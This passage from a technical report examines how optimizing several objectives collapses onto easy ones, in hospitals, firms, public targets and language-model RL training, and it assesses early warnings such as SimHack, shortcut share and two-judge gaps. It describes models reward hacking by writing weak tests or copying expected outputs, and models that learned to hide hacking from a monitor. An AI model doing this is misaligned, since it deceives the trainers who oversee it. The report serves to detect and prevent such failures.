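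Choosing easy cases raised productivity in the short term. Over the longer term, doctors more inclined to choose them were slower and brought in less revenue than their colleagues. KC and colleagues suggest that doctors learn less from easy cases. The doctors may also have differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that choosing easy patients made anyone less productive.

Effort here went to the quickest cases, but patients with harder cases remained in the queue for someone to treat. The finding therefore concerns who is treated first and by whom, and does not establish lasting neglect. Treating the quickest cases first also reduces the average wait.

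The researchers also ran a laboratory experiment, which they took as evidence that people choose easy tasks because finishing something feels good. The experiment deserves less confidence because one author, Francesca Gino, was responsible for collecting and analyzing its data, and the other three report that they never had access to the raw data. Their report appears on Many Co-Authors, a website about the sources of data in Gino's papers. The site was created after allegations of data manipulation in other papers, and Gino denies those allegations. She had no role in collecting or analyzing the hospital data.

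### One goal at a time

Firms commonly have dozens of performance measures. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Cyert and March argued that organizations often handle conflicting goals one at a time instead of weighing them against one another. *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2009) gives the example of Komatsu, a Japanese maker of construction machinery. Komatsu concentrated on quality in the early 1960s, on costs from 1965 to 1970, and then on expansion abroad, before returning to costs in the late 1970s.

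They used a computer simulation of a firm to study why such a narrow focus might help. The firm makes 24 yes-or-no decisions, each of which affects every goal. For each goal, the program gives every option a random value between 0 and 1, and the firm's score on that goal is the average value of the options it has chosen. In each round, the firm tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if no goal gets worse. This rule reflects evidence that people struggle to trade off unlike things, such as cost and quality.

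In the simplest version, the value of one decision does not depend on the others, and the outcome can be worked out by hand. Reversing a decision is equally likely to help or hurt each goal, so with G goals it helps all of them with probability (1/2)ᴳ. If one option is better for every goal, the firm ends up choosing it, and the better of two random values averages 2/3. Otherwise it keeps its original choice, which averages 1/2. The expected final score is therefore

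1/2 + 1/(3 × 2ᴳ)

This gives 0.67 for one goal and 0.58 for two, close to the simulation's 0.66 and 0.58. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, calculated in the same way. Under the first, a firm pursues a single goal and ignores the rest. Under the second, it keeps any change that raises its average over all goals.

| Goals | Changes acceptable at first | Score if no goal may worsen | Score with one goal pursued | Score with the average pursued |
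|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

With eight goals, almost every change hurts at least one of them, so the firm stays where it started. If it pursues a single goal, its performance on that goal rises to 0.67, but its performance on the other seven stays at about 0.50. A firm that could weigh the goals against one another would raise its performance on each to about 0.56.

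Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three ways to narrow the focus in firms with four departments whose decisions affected one another. The firm could pursue one goal permanently, switch goals at intervals, or give each department its own goal. All three gave higher average scores than pursuing every goal at once under the strict rule. They worked about equally well with four goals. With eight, dividing the goals between departments worked best, because someone was then working on each goal. Each switch sharply lowered the average score, because work on the new goal undid some of the progress on the old one. Switching still worked better than a permanent focus when the goals tended to conflict.

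The researchers acknowledge that the freeze depends on the assumption that managers cannot combine goals into one number. A neural network trained on a weighted sum combines its goals this way, so the simulation gives no reason to expect it to freeze. The strict rule is closer to training methods that reject any step that would worsen performance on a task.

Attending to goals in sequence works only if the earlier gains last. Evidence from the British scheme for family doctors is mixed. In the review by Ho and colleagues, recorded quality fell well below its earlier trend after rewards ended, most of all for complex checks. *Withdrawing performance indicators* (Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues, 2014) found that performance generally stayed stable, but other indicators still indirectly rewarded the same care.

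How well a firm handles several goals may also depend on how it coordinates its work. *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, from the McCombs School of Business, reports that firms with frequent face-to-face coordination or performance-based pay cope more easily than those that coordinate mainly through information technology. It recommends separate units when social and economic goals require different activities and skills, which is similar to dividing the goals between departments in the simulation.

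### Minimum standards and limits on compensation

If an organization must meet a minimum standard on every measure, it cannot make up for failing one by doing well on another. England's star ratings worked partly this way. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes how failing a few key targets could determine an organization's rating. Reported performance on those targets improved greatly, but the falsified records and delayed eye appointments arose under the same system.

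A minimum standard on a single measure can still let good results for some people make up for bad results for others. If three-quarters of emergency calls come from towns, an ambulance service can meet the 75% target by reaching every town call in time and no rural ones. Separate minimums for town and country would prevent this. Schools have a similar problem when officials count passes, because one pupil's pass makes up for another's failure.

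Minimums also give no reason to do better than the standard. Ambulance services aimed to meet the 75% target but not to exceed it. If the standard is far out of reach, as for a pupil who scores 20 when the pass mark is 50, a small improvement earns no credit. Too many minimums can obstruct progress. The strict rule in the simulation in effect sets a minimum for every goal at the firm's current level, and with eight goals it blocked nearly every change.

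A gentler approach is to keep a single score but reduce how far strengths can offset weaknesses. The United Nations Development Programme did this in 2010 with the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The index had previously been the ordinary average of the three. It became their geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product:

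index = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an ordinary average of 0.70, the same as a country with 0.7 on all three. Its geometric mean is only 0.62, while the balanced country's remains 0.70. The new formula also changes which improvements count most. Under the ordinary average, a small gain on any of the three raises the index by a third of that amount. Under the geometric mean, it raises the index by

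index / (3 × current score)

times the gain. For the unbalanced country, this factor is 0.69 for the weakest score and 0.23 for each of the others, so a gain where the country is weakest counts three times as much.

This affects the value of an improvement, not its cost. If raising the weakest score is more than three times as expensive as raising the others, a government that cares only about the index should still work on its strengths. The formula also assumes that low scores deserve priority, which may be wrong if a score is low because of poor data. The new formula changes how countries rank, but this is not evidence that the remedy works in practice. Governments receive no direct payment for a higher index, and a country's rank can change without any shift in its spending.

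## Measurements that reveal collapse early

Most of the failures described so far were noticed only after training had ended, or after a target had been in force for years. An earlier warning would let a trainer change the rewards, or return to a saved copy of the model, while the model still produces good answers to hard problems. Few experiments have measured the lead time of a warning, which is the number of training steps between the warning and the harm.

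### Editing answers before training

One test needs no training. The trainer takes answers from the untrained model, edits them in ways a model could easily learn, and records how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* runs this test on answers to 300 clinical cases. The table gives the average change in reward, on a scale of 100, under the weighted checklist and the two grouped versions described earlier.

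| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase keeps the meaning, so its effect of about one point indicates the noise in the judge's scores. Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the score by far more than that, while deleting the key advice lowers it by no more than the noise. If the two effects are additive, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one named item scores 6.4 points higher.

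Grouping the criteria removed the reward for naming items and reduced the damage when the researchers trained models. Even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, so the test can also expose weaknesses in a remedy.

The test was less successful at predicting the domains in which appropriateness would fall. The researchers repeated the naming edit in four domains and added another edit, which inserted correct and relevant material that nobody had asked for. The last column gives the change in appropriateness after training on the weighted sum.

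| Domain | Naming an item | Adding material | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

No cut-off in either of the first two columns separates writing, which improved, from the three domains that got worse. The naming edit did not reveal the decline in science, where it left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 answers. Adding material earned more reward in writing than in science or dialogue, so this edit would have wrongly flagged writing. Checking the edited answers for quality would not have prevented that mistake, because the added material made answers more likely to fail a criterion against padding in every domain, and most of all in writing.

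The researchers also chose edits that mirrored what trained models do. Someone with a new reward may not know which edits to try.

When simple rules determine the rewards, we can find a bad incentive by arithmetic alone, as with the tidy wrong answer at the start of the report. But accuracy fell in one of the two models that Yuan and colleagues trained on such rewards and rose in the other, so we can't use the edit test to predict whether a particular model will respond to the incentive.

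### Simulating a run in advance

Small training runs can provide information that the reward alone does not. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) used them in *SimHack* to predict when a larger model would start to exploit a loophole. They trained models with GRPO to solve programming problems. In one version, a model could pass by writing its own weak tests, and in the other, it could pass by copying the expected outputs of visible examples into its code. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploited the loophole.

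SimHack replaces the language model with a table of probabilities. For each problem, the table holds the chance that a rollout is correct, exploits the loophole or does neither. At each simulated step, the program draws rollouts from these probabilities, standardizes their rewards within each group as GRPO does, and updates the table. Let x be how far training has shifted the tendency toward one behavior on one problem, measured on a logarithmic scale. In simplified form, the update is

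new x = x + η(Ax + b)

where η is the step size. A describes how much the latest rollouts strengthen or weaken a shift that is already under way, and b is an additional push, which can come from rollouts on other problems. Deng and colleagues fitted the parameters behind A and b to records of real training runs.

SimHack used ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups, which could differ in the order of the problems, the number of rollouts or the learning rate. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average, or about 23 steps if the true median is step 200. An estimate from five real runs of the same set-up was off by 23.5%. The onset varies a lot between runs, and SimHack could average over 100 simulated runs. It also ranked the eight set-ups fairly well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted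 and actual order.

The model's initial behavior predicted the time to onset poorly by comparison. Some models that exploited the loophole more often before training took longer to reach the onset.

Deng and colleagues also used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems. In real training runs, the onset came on average 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings. It came sooner with an easy-to-hard ordering than with many of the alternatives. Deng and colleagues suggest that when the hard problems all come late, correct answers become rare and compete less with the loophole. Short, tidy wrong answers might spread for the same reason, but the experiment did not test this.

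Both loopholes are faulty measures because they give full credit to code that does not work. Deng and colleagues did not test SimHack on collapse between valid objectives. A trainer could try replacing the "exploits the loophole" category with "wrong, but short and well formatted". The method would still need a label for every rollout and records of earlier runs on the same pool of problems. An onset of 50% may also be too late to be useful if correct answers to the hard problems are already scarce.

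### Separate scores and the shortcut share

The simplest precaution during training is to plot each reward separately. In Yuan and colleagues' equal-weights run, accuracy fell by about two-thirds in five steps while the total rose, so someone watching only the total would have thought training was progressing steadily.

Separate averages still don't show which scores occur together. Yuan and colleagues therefore also tracked what can be called the shortcut share, the fraction of rollouts that are wrong but correctly formatted and short. If a, f and l are the average accuracy, format and length scores, and each reward is pass or fail, the shortcut share must be at least

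f + l − a − 1

At step 35 of their run this is below zero, so the averages are consistent with any share from zero to about 59%. At step 40 it is about 0.79, which is approximate because their length reward gave partial credit to some responses. The trainer has to calculate the share from individual rollouts, which takes almost no extra work because the scores already exist.

Their curves show the shortcut share rising quickly until it dominates the rollouts. They did not measure whether it rose before accuracy fell, or by how many steps. The invented scores below show how the shortcut share could give an earlier warning. Two runs are identical up to step 30, after which one collapses and the other recovers. The last column gives the share of eight-rollout groups in which accuracy varies, assuming all questions are equally hard.

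| Step | Accuracy | Format | Length | Total | Shortcut share | Groups where accuracy varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 5% | 98% |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.51 | 15% | 98% |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 40% | 98% |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 2.08 | 58% | 94% |
| 40, collapse | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.14 | 80% | 80% |
| 50, collapse | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.15 | 82% | 77% |
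| 40, recovery | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 2.29 | 58% | 97% |
| 50, recovery | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.44 | 47% | 99% |

Suppose the trainer sets alarms for any fall in the total, a drop in accuracy of more than 0.05 below its best value, a shortcut share above one-third, and accuracy that varies in fewer than 90% of groups. In the run that collapses, the shortcut alarm goes off first, at step 20, followed by the accuracy alarm at step 30 and the group alarm at step 40. The total never falls, so its alarm never goes off. This order depends on the thresholds, since an accuracy alarm set at 0.02 would also have gone off at step 20.

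### False alarms

The shortcut and accuracy alarms also go off in the run that recovers. At step 30 nothing in the table distinguishes the two runs, so any rule based on these scores must treat them alike. Liu and colleagues saw temporary dips of this kind in their mathematics runs.

Once nearly every response is short and well formatted, the shortcut share is just the share of wrong answers and adds nothing to the accuracy curve. In the recovering run, it is still 47% at step 50, although accuracy is higher than ever. The shortcut share is most useful while the easy rewards can still rise.

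Requiring two bad readings in a row would prevent the false accuracy alarm. By step 40, accuracy is only 0.04 below its best in the recovering run, but 0.23 below in the collapsing run. However, the trainer would learn of the collapse ten steps later, when accuracy has fallen to 0.18. Yuan and colleagues' model lost most of its accuracy in half that time. A sensible compromise is to save a copy of the model at the first warning and change the rewards only after the second. Saving a copy takes few resources, so a few false alarms do little harm.

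An early comparison between tasks can even mislead a trainer about which one needs help. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a model on three kinds of puzzle, it was at first better at logic puzzles than at arithmetic puzzles, but after about 50 steps arithmetic became its best task. A trainer who intervened early to improve arithmetic would have helped the task that needed it least.

### Groups that carry no signal

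The group alarm is late in the invented run because nearly all groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers until accuracy is quite low. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the trainer could get an earlier warning by calculating the same measure for only the hardest questions. Ramesh and colleagues used the measure to correct the mix of training data but did not test it as a predictor of neglect.

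Groups with only right answers also give no learning signal, so the measure can only be interpreted alongside the score. Ramesh and colleagues point out a similar ambiguity in GRPO's objective, which can have the same value for a task the model has mastered and one it cannot do at all.

The responses in a larger group are less likely to all receive the same reward, so a threshold chosen for one group size will not suit another. When each response receives several rewards, the trainer has to check the hard reward separately, because the total can vary even when the hard reward does not.

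### Signals inside the network

The scores describe what a model produces, but a trainer can also measure how quickly different parts of a network are changing. In their experiments on networks with two inputs, Wu and colleagues needed such a measure because the utilization rate described earlier is available only after training, from accuracy on test data. As a substitute they proposed the conditional learning speed. They first define the effective update of a set of parameters θ at one step as

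μ(θ) = |gradient|² / |θ|²

C is the sum of effective updates over all steps so far in the branch of the network that reads color images, and D is the corresponding sum for the connections that bring depth information into that branch. The speed for depth, given color, is log(D/C). The speed for color, given depth, is calculated the same way in the branch that reads depth images. The difference between the two speeds shows which input the network is learning from faster. If D is 8 and C is 2, the speed for depth is 1.39. If the sums in the depth branch are 1 for the connections from color and 4 for the branch's own updates, the speed for color is −1.39 and the difference is 2.77. In their experiments, Wu and colleagues intervened once the difference exceeded 0.01 or 0.1, depending on the dataset.

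The evidence that speed tracks utilization comes from many trained networks, including 27 trained on the object dataset and 60 on gestures. The differences in speed and in utilization had similar distributions, and both grew when the researchers penalized large parameters more heavily. The researchers did not report how early in a run speed could predict the final imbalance.

The measure also requires matching parts of the network to inputs. It might work for a network with a separate head for each task. But in a language model, accuracy and format depend on the same parameters, so there is no obvious way to calculate the measure.

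Gradient size is easier to define for objectives, but Wu and colleagues showed in language-model experiments that it is a poor way to compare them. It may still be useful for tracking one task over time. Using a negative cosine between two gradients as a warning sign would cause many false alarms, because conflict often increases late in a successful run.

### Held-out criteria and the timing of the clinical collapse

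None of the measurements above can detect a decline in something the rewards leave out. To detect that, the trainer needs to check a held-out criterion often. To find out when the clinical answers got worse, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained the smaller medical model again with three seeds and saved a copy every 50 steps. It scored each copy's answers to 300 conversations on the physicians' criteria.

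| Training | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 55.8 | 35.9 | 23.8 |
| ProRubric | 55.8 | 50.3 | 35.3 |

At every checkpoint, all three seeds trained on the weighted sum scored below all three trained with ProRubric. The score therefore distinguished the two rewards by the first checkpoint, one-sixth of the way through training, but 62% of the weighted sum's eventual loss had already occurred by then. The experiment does not show whether measuring at step 10 or 20 would have given a useful warning.

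More frequent checks can use small samples if they only need to detect a fall as large as 20 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 50 points, the difference between two averages of 100 answers each has a standard error of about 7 points, so a fall of 20 is nearly three standard errors. Using the same 100 conversations each time would usually reduce the error further. Detecting a fall of three points would take far more answers.

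### A second, stronger judge

When a language model judges the responses during training, part of any improvement may come from pleasing that judge. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) checked for this with a second judge. They trained models on medical and scientific checklists with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the same responses to questions from a separate benchmark. The stronger judge cost about 20 times as much per word, so they could afford it for occasional checks but not for every response generated in training.

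In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score both rose at first. Around step 240, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the stronger judge's score had fallen about 22 points from its peak by step 600.

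The size of the gap means little on its own, because one judge may be more lenient. If the training judge always adds 30 points to the true score, the gap stays at 30 and the two scores rise and fall together, so a fixed bias cannot explain one score rising while the other falls.

A bias that changes during training is harder to rule out. If the stronger judge penalizes long answers, its score could fall as answers grow, even if their content stays equally good. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this and also examined individual criteria and responses. The disagreements were almost entirely one-sided, with the training judge accepting many criteria that the stronger one rejected. The reverse never happened for more than 3.1% of criteria. Late in the science run, every response reached the length limit, and the text was largely repeated headings and placeholder lists.

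The clinical experiment showed a similar pattern. Before training, 27.5% of all the physicians' criteria were accepted by a judge from the same family as the training judge but rejected by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. After training on the weighted sum, this share was between 44% and 46% in all three seeds.

Two-judge monitoring gave a clearer warning on science than on medicine. In the medical run, the stronger judge's average score between steps 400 and 600 was only 3 points below its peak at step 240. The peak is the highest of about 30 readings, so chance alone would put it somewhat above the typical score. A trainer would have had to wait for several lower readings to recognize it as the peak.

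A widening gap is also a sign of a faulty measure, which can occur without any collapse onto an easy objective. The trainer can look for neglect by comparing the stronger judge's scores across kinds of criteria. Yang and colleagues did this at step 600, after testing their remedy, which leaves a random selection of criteria out of the reward at each step. Dropping about half the criteria raised the share of satisfied criteria about comparisons from 41.9% to 55.9%, but raised the share for examples only from 59.5% to 63.4%. Ordinary training had therefore neglected the analytical criteria more than necessary. They published this breakdown for only one late checkpoint, so it does not show how early the neglect would have become visible.

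### Which warnings have been tested?

The measurements differ in cost, but the larger difference is in how much evidence supports them as early warnings.

| Measurement | What it needs | When available | Lead time shown | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit test | Edited answers and the reward | Before training | None | Ignores what the model can learn |
| SimHack | Labelled rollouts from small runs | Before the main run | Onset predicted within 11% on average | Tested only on loopholes |
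| Separate scores | Logged rewards | Every step | None | Temporary dips |
| Shortcut share | Scores for each rollout | Every step | None | Becomes the error rate once easy rewards saturate |
| Groups where the hard reward varies | Scores for each rollout | Every step | None | Low for mastered and impossible tasks alike |
| Conditional learning speed | Gradients for each part of the network | Every step | None | The faster input may be the better one |
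| Gradient size and cosine | A gradient for each objective | Every step | None | Size differs by task, and conflict rises late in good runs |
| Held-out criteria | New answers and a reliable judge | Each checkpoint | None, since the loss was already large by step 50 | Errors by the judge |
| Two-judge gap | A stronger judge | Every 20 steps in the tests | Decline visible well before the run ended | A bias that changes with style |

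Only SimHack has predicted when a failure would occur, and that failure was the exploitation of a loophole. Held-out criteria and the two-judge gap have detected real declines during training but have not predicted them, so they are useful for deciding when to stop a run. The shortcut share and the share of informative groups are plausible early warnings of collapse between valid objectives. Testing them would require many runs, some that collapse and some that recover, with thresholds fixed beforehand. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues recorded for loopholes show what such a test could look like.

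### Audits in schools and public services

Organizations can use the same approach by measuring something that no one is rewarded for. Under the English waiting-time targets described by Bevan and Hood, for example, patient surveys also covered the time spent in emergency departments but did not count toward the target.

The share of patients who spent less than four hours there was at first about 8 percentage points higher in the official records than in the surveys, and 19 points higher by 2004/05. Only about two-fifths of the recorded improvement appeared in the surveys. As with two judges, the growth of the gap is more informative than its size. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but that error would have to change over time to explain the growth. However, the surveys were too infrequent to give much early warning, and they tested whether the records were accurate, not whether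 hospitals had neglected a harder target.

Schools could compare scores on a test that has consequences for teachers with scores on a similar test that has none. If scores rise by 10 points on the first and 2 on the second, most of the gain may be specific to the first test. The comparison can mislead if pupils try less hard when nothing depends on the result, or if the tests cover different material. It also reveals little about which pupils the school has neglected. To identify them, officials need to compare gains among pupils with similar earlier scores, as Neal and Schanzenbach did in Chicago.

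Another check is to look for results bunched just on the successful side of a threshold. Suppose an ambulance service with an eight-minute target records 900 calls answered in seven to eight minutes and 300 in eight to nine, when past records suggest about 600 in each. Crews may have reached the extra 300 patients sooner, or someone may have altered the records, as apparently happened at some English services. The times alone cannot distinguish these explanations, but vehicle location data might.

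A check for bunching would also miss the services' alleged neglect of rural calls, which is the part of that case most like collapse. Those calls might take 15 minutes, far from the threshold. A service could reveal any such neglect directly by reporting response times for town and country separately each month.

### When a warning becomes a target

A warning is informative because the learner has had no incentive to change the warning itself, only its work. Adding the warning to the reward creates that incentive. Suppose the trainer of the collapsed run above deducts 1.5 points from every short, tidy wrong answer. Such an answer now earns 0.5 points, while a wrong answer over the length limit still earns 1, so the model can escape the penalty by writing longer wrong answers. If half of the shortcut responses change in this way, the shortcut share falls from 80% to 40%, but accuracy stays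 at 0.18.

Deng and colleagues give the same reason for trying to predict reward hacking instead of penalizing it during training. They cite earlier work in which models that lost reward for visible hacking learned to hide it from the monitor.

In work with checklists, Yang and colleagues tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. POW3R resembles the group alarm, except that the variation directly changes the reward. Between steps 400 and 600, the resulting model averaged 27.0% under the stronger judge, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training. The training judge's unjustified passes also rose, from 40.4% to 42.2% of criteria. Yang and colleagues suggest that the criteria that vary most may be the ones the model is learning to exploit. The differences are small and come from one run with the method's default settings.

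The clinical researchers tried the most direct version, adding a criterion to the reward that closely resembled their held-out measure. Appropriateness rose, but edits to the untrained model's answers show that the new criterion penalized padding and barely penalized missing advice. The training judge marked the original answers as failing the criterion 54.0% of the time. Adding checklist terms raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the key advice raised it only to 57.1%, about the same as a harmless paraphrase (56.3%). A higher appropriateness score is therefore weaker evidence of better medical advice after training on this criterion than it was before.

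Using a warning measure to stop a run or choose between saved models puts less optimization pressure on the measure than adding it to the reward does, but it still puts some. If a trainer compares 50 models on a held-out score and keeps the best, that score will partly reflect luck. A second held-out measure, not used in any of these choices, gives a fairer estimate of the chosen model's quality.
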